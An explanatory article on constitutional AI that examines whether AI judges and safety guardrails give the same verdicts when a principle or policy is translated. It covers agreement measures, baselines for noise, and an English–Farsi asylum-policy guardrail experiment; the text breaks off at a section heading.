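# Do AI judges give the same verdict when a constitution's principles are translated?

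## How a written principle becomes a feedback label, and where language enters

Constitutional AI trains a language model using written rules in place of some human judgements. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. A second language model, the AI judge, compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its recorded verdicts, called feedback labels, become training data. The judge is given the principle in one language, usually English, but people later write to the trained model in many languages. Experiments can measure whether the verdict stays the same when the language changes.

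Before constitutional AI, developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers compare pairs of answers, typically tens of thousands of them, and the model learns from their choices. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic kept the human labels for helpfulness but had a model supply the labels for harmlessness. Their training began with the model criticising and rewriting its own answers, followed by the feedback stage.

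### One comparison, step by step

A comparison begins with a prompt. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts for harmlessness. People wrote 42,496 of these while trying to provoke bad answers, and a model wrote the rest. In an invented example, a user writes, "My new neighbour won't tell me where she works. How can I find out?"

The model in training produces two responses. Response A reads: "Search for her full name on a professional networking site, and check her car for a company parking permit." Response B reads: "Ask her again when you know her better. If she still doesn't want to say, leave it."

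The software now draws one principle at random from the constitution, which in the 2022 work had 16 for this purpose. Suppose it draws "Choose the response that least invades privacy". This is principle 30 of the 75 in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), which came from a consultation of about 1,000 Americans.

The judge receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the principle, the two responses as options A and B, and the unfinished line "The answer is:". A few worked examples in the same format precede it, each with its own randomly drawn principle. In the basic version, the software reads the probability the judge assigns to each option, without having the judge write anything, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. If A gets 0.12 and B gets 0.48, the label for B is 0.48 / (0.12 + 0.48)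 = 0.80. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than rounding every verdict to 0 or 1.

The labels then train a preference model, a language model that gives any prompt and response a single score. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that this model scores each response independently, and that training pushes the better response's score above the other's. In the usual formula, the preference model's estimate that B is better is σ(s_B − s_A), where s_A and s_B are the scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A label of 0.80 pulls the two scores towards a gap of about 1.4. The final stage uses neither the judge nor the principle. The model in training writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that score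 well.

Suppose that translating the privacy principle into Spanish lowers the label for B from 0.80 to 0.55. B still wins, so the flip rate, which counts only changed winners, records no difference, but the gap that training aims for shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.2. Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that reasons step by step. Such a judge tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, so they clamped its labels to between 0.40 and 0.60. A drop from 0.97 to 0.65 then has no effect on the preference model, because both labels become 0.60. The model is affected only by changes that start or end between 0.40 and 0.60, or that cross that range.

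The random draw limits the effect of one badly translated principle. With 16 principles and an even draw, each governs about 11,400 comparisons, so a bad translation of one would directly affect about six percent of the harmlessness labels. Kundu and colleagues, who wanted to discourage five traits such as a stated desire for power, wrote four principles for each trait and drew one at random for every question, because earlier work had found that a mixture of principles makes the preference model more robust. They also built a constitution around roughly one instruction, to do what is best for humanity, and a mistranslation of that instruction would affect every label produced with it.

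Some newer research prompts don't draw a principle at random. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes one prompt in which the judge votes on each principle separately, with "None" available where a principle cannot apply, and another in which the judge reads the whole constitution and picks the better response overall. In the second case, a badly translated principle appears in every prompt, but the judge weighs it alongside all the others.

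A principle's wording can affect the verdict even before anyone translates it. Anthropic's 2023 list includes a principle that favours the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". Neither response about the neighbour contains such information, though response A explains how to get it. A judge applying this principle literally would rate the two responses nearly equal, whereas "least invades privacy" clearly favours B. A translator who has to choose one rendering of "invades privacy" could affect the verdict in the same way.

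### Written principles in current training

The large developers have moved on from the 2022 recipe. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it had replaced the list of standalone principles behind its Claude models with a long explanatory document. Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, so something like the feedback label remains. It is now based on pages of reasons, which give a translator much more context but also many more sentences to mistranslate.

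The constitution's text can also affect training without any verdict. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude reread conversations alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the responses to fit it. When they left this step out, the rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), no single method teaches all of it. For its reasoning models, OpenAI has used a reward model that can read the written safety policies when it scores outputs during training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) contrasts this approach with constitutional AI, where the rules are used to produce labels but are never shown to the trained model. Deliberative alignment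 also teaches the model the text of the rules, so the language of that text could affect the model directly, without going through the judge. Experiments on judges therefore cover only part of the effect language might have on such a model.

### Choosing between two responses, or scoring one

Bai and colleagues' judge picked the better of two responses, which is called pairwise judging. A constitution can also be used for pointwise judging, in which the judge scores each response on its own. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss language model, used another model, Qwen3-32B, to score answers on controversial issues by how closely they followed the eleven articles of a Swiss AI Charter.

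Results about scores don't always carry over to pairwise choices, or the reverse. Suppose a judge gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 4 when working in English, and 1 and 3 when working in Spanish. The ranking is the same, so a developer who trains on choices gets the same label, but one who trains on raw scores gets a lower reward for the same behaviour. Choices can also change when scores don't. Two nearly equal responses may both score 4 in either language, but a pairwise judge that can't declare a tie has to pick one, and a small effect from the wording may be enough to reverse its pick.

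Much of the multilingual evidence comes from pointwise, or direct, scoring. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use AI judges across languages or in low-resource languages such as Yoruba, which have little text available for training. It lists 17 under direct scoring and nine under pairwise comparison, with two in both.

Most such judges also work from a rubric, a set of written scoring criteria, rather than a constitution. Like a principle, a rubric is ordinary prose in the judge's prompt that describes what counts as good, and it can be translated. But rubrics tend to be narrower. One of the English prompts in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) has the judge decide, yes or no, whether a set of retrieved passages supports one sentence of an answer, without using outside knowledge. The judge can check the sentence against the passages,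 but it has nothing comparable to check "least invades privacy" against. A judge that applies a factual rubric consistently in ten languages might therefore still apply a principle about values inconsistently.

Developers can turn principles into much more specific rubrics. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) breaks Claude's constitution into behaviours that a judge scores one at a time. Excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback are separate criteria, and a factual answer isn't marked down for lacking criticism when the situation didn't call for any. The privacy principle would probably need at least two such criteria, one for disclosing private facts and one for helping somebody obtain them. The rubric then spells out much of what the original sentence left to the judge, so a translator can see it.

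### Four places for language to vary

Language can vary in the principle, in the instructions around it, in the prompt and responses, and in the judge's own reasoning. In the neighbour example, the principle is the single sentence about privacy. The surrounding instructions are everything that tells the judge what to do with that sentence, including the worked examples and the required form of the answer. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, instead separate the material under judgement from its "context", which includes the judge's role, the rubric and the output format. That division suits their purpose, but it groups the standard with the instructions around it.

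The prompt and the responses can also be in different languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a study of models that assess their own answers, treats the languages of the question, the response and the checking prompt as separate variables.

The basic 2022 procedure includes no reasoning from the judge, and the yes-or-no prompt above forbids it. Other judges must explain their scores. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge writes at least 90 characters before its score, which follows a tag in English, Spanish or Basque. A judge could read a Spanish principle and reason about it in English. It would then be relying on its own translation, which no experimenter has checked.

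In practice researchers use a handful of arrangements. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compare English instructions with foreign-language content, a fully translated prompt, and a procedure that first turns the content into English. With Spanish as the other language, and an all-English run as the point of comparison, the options look like this:

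| Arrangement | Principle | Surrounding instructions | Prompt and responses | Possible sources of a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English throughout | English | English | English | None: this is the baseline |
| English standard, foreign content | English | English | Spanish | The content's language, or its translation |
| Everything translated | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Any of the three |
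| Content turned back into English | English | English | Spanish, then English | Translation errors |
| Translated principle only | Spanish | English | English | The principle's language or wording |

For practical reasons, AI judges are often given English instructions even when the content they judge is in another language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) leaves the judge's prompt untranslated so that translation quality cannot influence the score. That is sensible for grading legal answers, but such work cannot show how translating the standard would have affected the verdicts.

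Translating the principle and translating the content are different experiments. Translating the content tests whether a judge using an English constitution treats Spanish-speaking and English-speaking users alike, while translating the principle tests whether a Spanish constitution would have produced the same labels for the same conversations. A judge may pass one test and fail the other. For example, it could understand the privacy principle in Yoruba but still misread a long Yoruba answer.

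The word "instruction" adds to the confusion between translating principles and translating the content being judged. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated the "instruction" and both responses of 419 test items into Chinese, but "instruction" there means the user's request, so the experiment tests translated content. Yin told the translating model to preserve every mistake in the responses, since correcting the weaker answer would have spoiled the comparison. Someone translating a principle instead has to find wording that expresses the same concept.

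Most published evidence concerns translated content rather than translated principles. Mehrabi and colleagues observe that earlier multilingual studies of judges kept the prompt template fixed, and *Challenges and Recommendations* lists only two of its 33 papers as testing a judge's internal consistency. Mehrabi and colleagues come closer to testing translated principles with a fully translated prompt, which they can compare with an English prompt on identical content. But the translated prompt changes the instructions, the rubric and the score definitions all at once, so a change in score may come from the rubric or from the sentence that tells the judge how to answer.

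An experiment that puts only the privacy sentence in Spanish and keeps everything else in English would still need one more check, because a judge that ignores the principle will also give the same verdict in both languages. Judges have preferences of their own. When OpenAI described in August 2025 a model that ranks responses by the Model Spec, it warned that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influences the ranking. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested how far written principles can override such preferences by reversing a set of human labels and extracting principles to match. On 324 test pairs, judging by those principles raised agreement with the reversed labels from 34 to 61 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance in a smaller run. A translation study could use the same reversal by telling the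 judge, in each language, to choose the response that *most* invades privacy and checking whether it switches from B to A.

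## How agreement between languages is measured

A researcher can compare the Spanish and English versions of a principle by giving the judge the same responses under both and counting the verdicts that change. The share that changes is the flip rate, and the remainder is the raw agreement. If the judge can declare a tie, the researcher also has to decide whether a change between a tie and a preference counts as a flip. Yin allowed ties and counted a move from "B" to "tie" as a flip, the same as a move from "B" to "A".

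Raw agreement can be misleading when two versions agree often only because both give nearly every item the same label. Researchers therefore also report a figure that corrects for chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose a judge labels 100 responses "complies" or "violates" under the privacy principle, once with the principle in English and once in Spanish, and 90 of the labels match. Cohen's kappa compares this observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if each version kept its own mix of labels but handed them out at random:

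kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse than chance.

If the judge labels 50 responses "complies" under each version, random labels would match half the time, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If it labels 95 responses "complies" under each version, random labels would match 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 of the time, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

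| | Labels split evenly | Mostly "complies" |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions "complies" | 45 | 90 |
| English "complies", Spanish "violates" | 5 | 5 |
| English "violates", Spanish "complies" | 5 | 5 |
| Both versions "violates" | 45 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The bottom-left and bottom-right kappas differ because of the "both versions violates" row. In the second case, each version finds five violations, but they have none in common. The 90 percent agreement does not show this problem, which matters to a developer who wants the judge to catch invasions of privacy.

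Kappa doesn't show the direction of the flips. Suppose that in the evenly split case all ten flips go from "complies" in English to "violates" in Spanish, so that the judge gives 55 "complies" labels in English and 45 in Spanish. Kappa is still about 0.80, but the Spanish principle is stricter, and a model trained on its labels would learn a stricter rule. Flips in both directions would mostly add noise. Reporting how often the judge gives each label in each language would help distinguish these cases.

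### More than two languages

Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two language versions. For each response, it takes the share of language pairs whose verdicts agree. If the verdict is "complies" in three of four languages and "violates" in the fourth, three of the six pairs agree, so the share is 0.5. The observed agreement is the average of these shares over all responses. The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. The formula for kappa is then the same as Cohen's.

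Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It still works when some verdicts are missing. It can also treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5, which makes it useful for pointwise judging.

Agreement with English can be higher than agreement among all the languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* tests Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts, on exam answers in 23 languages. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 93.4 percent of the time on average, and its Fleiss' kappa across all the languages was 0.81. Half of the answers are correct, so a good judge's labels split about evenly. With that split, a kappa of 0.81 means that an average pair of languages agreed about 90 percent of the time. This is lower than the agreement with English because two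 languages can differ from English on different answers. GPT-6.1 was more consistent, with 97.8 percent agreement with English and a kappa of 0.95, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B was less consistent, with 85.7 percent and 0.63.

### Why both figures are needed

The corrected figure can also mislead when labels are very unbalanced, as safety labels often are. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess 300 answers to questions such as requests for financial advice, in English and five machine-translated versions. One criterion was whether the answer was a refusal, and almost none were. The judge Command-A had 99.89 percent raw agreement across languages but an alpha of 0.00. GPT-4o-Mini had 100 percent agreement but an undefined alpha, because when a judge uses only one label, the expected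 agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

Command-A's raw agreement and its alpha of 0.00 are exactly what a single stray "refusal" among 1,800 verdicts would produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 99.88 percent agreement, had an alpha of 0.86. One answer labelled a refusal in all six languages, plus one stray verdict elsewhere, would produce that alpha. The gap between 0.00 and 0.86 may therefore depend on how a judge treated one answer. The raw figure shows that there was hardly anything to disagree about, and the corrected figure is a sign that high agreement may mean little. A developer testing a privacy principle would do better to include plenty of responses that violate it.

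Raw agreement and kappa also have to be calculated from the same verdicts to be comparable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human labels on a standard test and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511. But correcting 0.849 for chance would give 0.70 with two equally common labels, and more with three. The raw figure excludes items that people had called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

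### Consistency is not correctness

A judge that answers "yes, it complies" to everything has a flip rate of zero in every language, as does a pairwise judge that always picks response A. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs, with reliability above 0.95, but strongly favored the response in one position.

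Consistency can fall when accuracy rises. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one change to the judging procedure raised accuracy on a set of multilingual exam questions from 56.2 to 58.5 percent, while Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.55 to 0.50.

Where an answer key exists, researchers can sort verdicts that change in translation into new errors and corrections. In low-resource languages, 10.5 percent of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in translation, and only 1.4 percent changed the other way. The privacy principle has no answer key, so researchers can only compare the judge's verdicts with people's.

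### What a flip rate has to beat

If 12 percent of verdicts change when a principle is translated, language may have little to do with it, because AI judges also change their verdicts without any translation.

AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the identical prompt runs twice. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of verdicts differed from one run to another, depending on the judge and the test. The changes were concentrated on close calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate at which verdicts flipped on reruns from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

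Yin's translation experiment has no rerun baseline, but these figures help estimate how much of its result could be noise. With the content in Chinese, GPT-4.1 Mini changed 14.4 percent of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14.2 percent. If GPT-4.1 Mini changes about 8 percent on a plain rerun, more than half of its figure could be noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed no more than about 3 percent on reruns in any of Ayyagari's tests, so it may be more sensitive to language than GPT-4.1 Mini, despite the similar totals. This comparison is rough because the test items were different.

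Another baseline is how often a verdict changes when the two responses swap positions. Yin found that swapping them in English changed 12.1 percent of verdicts on average, and that translating the content into Chinese changed a similar share, 11.1 to 14.4 percent. The effect of order also varies widely between judges. On a different test, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* found that GPT-6.1 picked the same response in both orders 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. A researcher who always shows the responses in the same order could also mistake a judge's fixed preference for position A for agreement between languages.

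Every translation is also a rewording, so rewording within one language is the most important baseline for a translated principle. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on five English wordings of each instruction. For example, one rewording of "Is the response understandable?" asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt was run repeatedly, but averaged 0.40 across wordings. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Some of the judges' drop may come from real differences in meaning, since people asked whether pairs of wordings set the same task rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. But those differences affected the human annotators far less than the judges.

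*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of rewording from variation between identical runs by showing each item to the judge twice with each of two wordings. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered raw agreement by 18 points more than rerunning did when the judge rated a summary's coherence from one to five. The additional drop was about 6 points when the judge checked a fact and 4.5 when it chose the better of two responses, the task closest to constitutional AI. After allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, the 4.5-point estimate was too uncertain to establish that the drop exceeded two points.

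Subtracting rerun noise can make an inconsistent judge look robust to rewording. On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict every time on a rerun and 66.8 percent of the time after rewording, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5 points, from 67.0 to 61.6 percent, because its rerun agreement was already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result when rerun agreement is below 90 percent.

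### A design that isolates the translated principle

Most studies use one translation of each text, so an unlucky word choice looks the same as an effect of the language. A crossed design avoids this by having the AI judge the same responses under every version of every principle.

Take 200 pairs of responses, the 16 principles of the 2022 constitution, and five languages. Each principle needs several versions per language, say four: in English the original and three rewordings, and in each other language four translations by people who haven't seen one another's work. The responses and the surrounding instructions stay in English throughout. With both response orders and three runs of everything, this comes to 200 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 384,000 verdicts per judge. At the $2.95 per 1,000 items that *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* records for GPT-6.1 on a test of response quality, the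 bill would be around $1,100. Using Spanish as the example, the comparisons would reveal the following:

| Comparison on the same responses | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| One wording, run again | Random variation in the judge |
| One wording, responses swapped | Preference for a position |
| Two English wordings | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Two Spanish translations | Effect of the translator's choices |
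| English wordings against Spanish translations | Effect of the language, after subtracting the effect of phrasing |
| Flips under one principle against flips under the others | Whether the trouble lies in one concept or in Spanish generally |
| A principle against its reversal, in each language | Whether the judge applies the principle at all |

For a given pair of responses, the subtraction in the fifth row simplifies to (p − q)², where p is the probability that the judge picks B under a randomly chosen English wording and q is the same probability for a Spanish translation. Two English wordings disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two Spanish ones with 2q(1 − q), and one of each with p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives (p − q)², which is zero when the language makes no difference, even if the judge is noisy.

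Suppose verdicts differ on 8 percent of pairs between two English wordings of a principle, on 10 percent between two Spanish translations, and on 10 percent between an English and a Spanish version. The English-Spanish figure is only one point above the within-language average of 9 percent, though a researcher who had only that figure might report a 10 percent language effect. The one-point excess could mean that Spanish reverses the verdict on one pair in a hundred, or that it shifts the chance of picking B by 10 points on every pair. The results for individual pairs would show which. If verdicts differed between the English and Spanish versions on 25 percent of pairs, the excess would be 16 points, and the Spanish version would be much more like a different principle in its effect.

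Every item has to be tested with every wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed each item under only one of ten pairs of wordings, so they can't tell whether a particular wording is less stable or just happened to be used with harder items. The same problem would arise if each translator handled different principles.

A study also needs more than one judge. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions and rubric together, Gemma 3's average score on identical inputs rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32. Averaging the two gives a rise of about 0.26, which hides the fact that the judges moved in opposite directions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends starting with a small crossed pilot study, and finds that the choice of judge is most often the largest source of variation,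 while further repetitions matter much less. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, adds that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the judge's output, and that even three phrasings give an imprecise estimate of how much phrasing matters. A researcher with a limited budget would therefore do better to cut reruns than translations. The 384,000 verdicts also come from only 16 principles, and that small number limits any conclusion about principles in general.

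### How often researchers check judges against people

Few studies of AI judges cover languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mention AI judges, 49 also mention multilingual or low-resource settings, and only 33 of those use a model to evaluate text. The search would have missed papers that name a particular language without using those general terms, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

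Of the 33 papers, 23 compare the judge with human verdicts or an answer key in at least one language, sometimes only English. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for example, built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers make no such comparison. Three of these use the judge on text in low-resource languages, including one by Thakur and colleagues (2025) that covers 18 languages and treats the judge's preferences as correct by default.

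Existing checks of AI judges against people give reason for caution. According to the survey, Watts and colleagues (2024) found an average kappa between people and AI judges of 0.49 for pairwise choices in South Asian languages and 0.31 for direct scoring, with particularly low agreement in Bengali and Odia. Fu and Liu's average of about 0.3 measures how well a judge agrees with itself across 25 languages, not how well it agrees with people.

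The survey recommends human evaluation of at least a small subset in each low-resource language. In a study of translated principles, human verdicts would also help explain why the AI judge's verdict changes between languages. Spanish speakers could judge a set of responses using the Spanish principle, English speakers could judge the same responses using the English one, and some bilingual people could do both. If the bilingual people's verdicts change along with the AI judge's, the translation has probably changed the principle, and if they don't, the judge is more likely at fault.

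## The same response judged under a standard written in two languages

The closest published test of a translated constitution is an experiment on guardrails, the software that checks a chatbot's messages against a written safety policy. Many guardrails are language models, so they act as AI judges, with the policy as their constitution. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by the AI company Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and colleagues tested whether three such judges reach the same verdict on the same response when the policy is in Farsi instead of English.

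### An asylum policy in English and Farsi

The researchers wrote 30 questions that an asylum seeker might ask a chatbot or an official might use to prepare an interview, and added human-checked Farsi versions. In one, a user asks whether parents in Iran can send money abroad in cryptocurrency and which exemptions from sanctions cover education. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered all 60 questions, giving 180 responses, half in each language.

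Many clauses of the policy read like principles in a constitution. For example, a response must show awareness of the real conditions asylum seekers face, such as the risk of detention, and must not imply that all refugees share the same religion or level of education.

Each judge assessed every response twice, once under each version of the policy. FlowJudge scores responses from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, with higher scores for better compliance. The third judge, GPT-5-nano, answers true or false. For FlowJudge and Glider, the researchers counted a verdict as changed only if the score moved by at least two points. For GPT-5-nano, they ran the experiment three times and averaged the number of changed verdicts.

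| Responses from | FlowJudge | Glider | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Mistral Small | 1 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

FlowJudge changed 0 to 3.3 percent of its verdicts, Glider 36 to 53 percent, and GPT-5-nano 10 to 21 percent, depending on which model wrote the responses.

Pakzad and colleagues warn that FlowJudge may look almost perfectly consistent because it is very lenient. Its average scores all lay between 4.16 and 4.96, so most responses got a 4 or a 5 under either policy. A score can only drop by two points if the judge finds something seriously wrong, and FlowJudge rarely did. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, scored the same responses by hand and gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of 3.55, while FlowJudge gave them 4.65 under the English policy and 4.82 under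 the Farsi one.

Many smaller changes also fall below the two-point threshold. For Mistral Small's 30 English answers, FlowJudge's average rose from 4.20 under the English policy to 4.86 under the Farsi one, a total gain of about 20 points. At most one of those answers moved by two points or more, and it can't have contributed more than four points. The other 16 points must have come from one-point gains, so at least 17 of the 30 scores changed. One point is a quarter of the scale, so these changes matter to a developer who trains on raw scores.

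### Which way the verdicts moved

The next table shows how the average score, or the number of rejections, changed when the policy switched from English to Farsi.

| Responses | FlowJudge, change in average | Glider, change in average | GPT-5-nano, rejections out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Farsi | −0.04 | −0.49 | 2 → 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | +0.13 | −0.62 | 3 → 1 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | +0.07 | +0.13 | 2 → 4 |
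| GPT-4o, English | +0.40 | −0.40 | 4 → 3 |
| Mistral Small, Farsi | +0.17 | −0.38 | 7 → 5 |
| Mistral Small, English | +0.66 | −1.20 | 11 → 3 |

Glider was stricter under the Farsi policy in five of the six rows. The researchers write that the English policy consistently produced higher Glider scores, but GPT-4o's Farsi answers averaged 1.30 under the English policy and 1.43 under the Farsi one. FlowJudge, by contrast, was more lenient under the Farsi policy in five of the six rows.

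The same Farsi text made one judge stricter and another more lenient, so much of the effect probably depends on how each judge handles Farsi, not just on whether the translation tightened or loosened the policy. Mehrabi and colleagues saw the same split between Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse.

Averages also understate how much Glider's verdicts moved. Across GPT-4o's 60 responses, Glider's total score fell by 8 points under the Farsi policy, but the scores of 24 responses changed by at least two points each. Those changes add up to at least 48 points, so the increases must have totaled at least 20 points and the decreases at least 28. A developer who corrected for Glider's average strictness in Farsi would still be left with most of the changed labels.

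GPT-5-nano shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It rejected 5 of Gemini's 60 responses under each policy, so it looks equally strict in both languages, yet an average of 6 verdicts differed. With five rejections on each side, six differences mean that the two policies agreed on only two rejections, and that each rejected three responses the other accepted. Raw agreement is 90 percent, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.35. (This combines one set of counts with an average over three runs, so it is approximate.)

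GPT-5-nano's rejection count was closer to the human annotator's under the Farsi policy than under the English one. Of 180 responses, it rejected 20 under the Farsi policy and 29 under the English one, while the annotator's scores amounted to 7 rejections. Glider, which was already much stricter than the annotator, usually gave scores closer to the annotator's under the English policy.

### How much of the change is noise

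Pakzad and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano three times to check whether the differences were more than random variation, but they report only the average number of differences between English and Farsi. The useful baseline would be how often GPT-5-nano's verdict changes between runs with the same English policy.

Averaging over runs doesn't remove this noise. If GPT-5-nano changed 10 percent of its verdicts on every rerun, its English and Farsi verdicts would differ about 10 percent of the time even if language made no difference, and the average over a hundred runs would still be about 10 percent. Ayyagari found that other judges changed up to 9.7 percent of their verdicts on reruns, so the 10 percent difference on Gemini's responses could be entirely noise. The 21 percent difference on Mistral Small's responses is harder to explain as noise. Random variation should also change verdicts in both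 directions, but GPT-5-nano's rejections of Mistral Small's English answers fell from 11 to 3.

FlowJudge and Glider ran only once, because of limits on time and memory. Across the three sets of responses, 43 percent of Glider's scores changed by two or more points. Only an extremely erratic judge would vary that much through randomness alone, but the experiment can't rule that out.

Glider's written explanations are better evidence that the language mattered. Under the Farsi policy, it criticised one response for describing "Qadiran" as a "Mujtahid", although neither word appears in the response. In another case, it assumed that the user was Syrian, although the question mentioned no nationality. The researchers saw invented details more often when the policy, or the question and response, were in Farsi. A low score based on an invented detail is a failure of comprehension, so it can't show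 whether the Farsi policy is stricter.

Some clauses of the policy would be hard to apply in any language. The judges had to assess factual accuracy without being able to look anything up. When a user whose claim had been rejected in Milan asked how long they had to appeal, the models' answers varied between about 15 and 30 days, yet FlowJudge still praised responses as factual and fully compliant. A judge that has to guess at the facts can easily change its verdict when the wording changes. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) reports that Mozilla.ai has since begun testing judges with access to tools, in English paired with Farsi and English paired with Spanish. Mozilla.ai has not yet published the results.

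The experiment used a single Farsi version of the policy and no reworded English version, so it can't separate the effect of Farsi from that of one translator's choices. It also can't show which clause caused a change, because each judge applied the whole policy at once. The human annotator scored each response only once, on the grounds that the two policies mean the same thing. Those scores help show which judge is too lenient, but they don't test whether the translation preserved the policy's meaning.

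### Accuracy with a translated rubric

Other researchers have translated a rubric and measured whether the judge still answers correctly. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* has the cleanest test. It gave the judge, Jev, the same non-English material with the instructions and criteria either in English or in the material's language.

| Task | Verdicts | English instructions | Translated instructions | Difference, with 95% interval |
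|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking exam answers, 22 languages | 13,684 | 89.39% | 89.21% | −0.18 (−0.39 to 0.04) |
| Choosing the better response, 8 languages | 976 | 67.42% | 67.02% | −0.39 (−1.16 to 0.37) |

Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The same was true of a third task, in which Jev rated responses from one to five.

But a judge can be equally accurate in both languages and still give different verdicts. Jev was wrong about 10.61 percent of the exam answers with English instructions and 10.79 percent with translated ones. If it made nearly all its mistakes on the same answers both times, only about 0.2 percent of its verdicts changed. If it made them on completely different answers, 21.4 percent changed, or more than 2,900 of the 13,684. On the preference task, where Jev was wrong about a third of the time, up to 66 percent of verdicts could have changed. This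 matters more for constitutional AI than for grading exams, because each changed verdict changes a training label even if the total number of errors stays the same.

We can estimate from the published intervals how many verdicts changed. Suppose that a share *f* of verdicts switch between right and wrong, independently across items. The difference in accuracy over *n* items then has a standard error of about √(*f*/*n*). For the preference task, the interval implies a standard error of about 0.39 percentage points, so with 976 pairs, *f* is about 1.5 percent. A flip rate of 10 percent would have made the interval more than twice as wide.

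The same calculation gives about 1.6 percent for the exam answers, but it is less reliable there. If translated instructions made Jev more likely to say yes, it would judge correct answers more accurately and wrong answers to the same questions less accurately. These changes would cancel out and leave the interval narrow. On preferences, which are closer to constitutional AI, the estimate suggests that translating the instructions hardly affected Jev.

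But this is only one judge, and it is unusual because it doesn't generate text. On the preference task, the researchers also averaged its probabilities over both orders of the responses, which removes some of the noise. A judge that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to make mistakes.

### Weaker judges lose more

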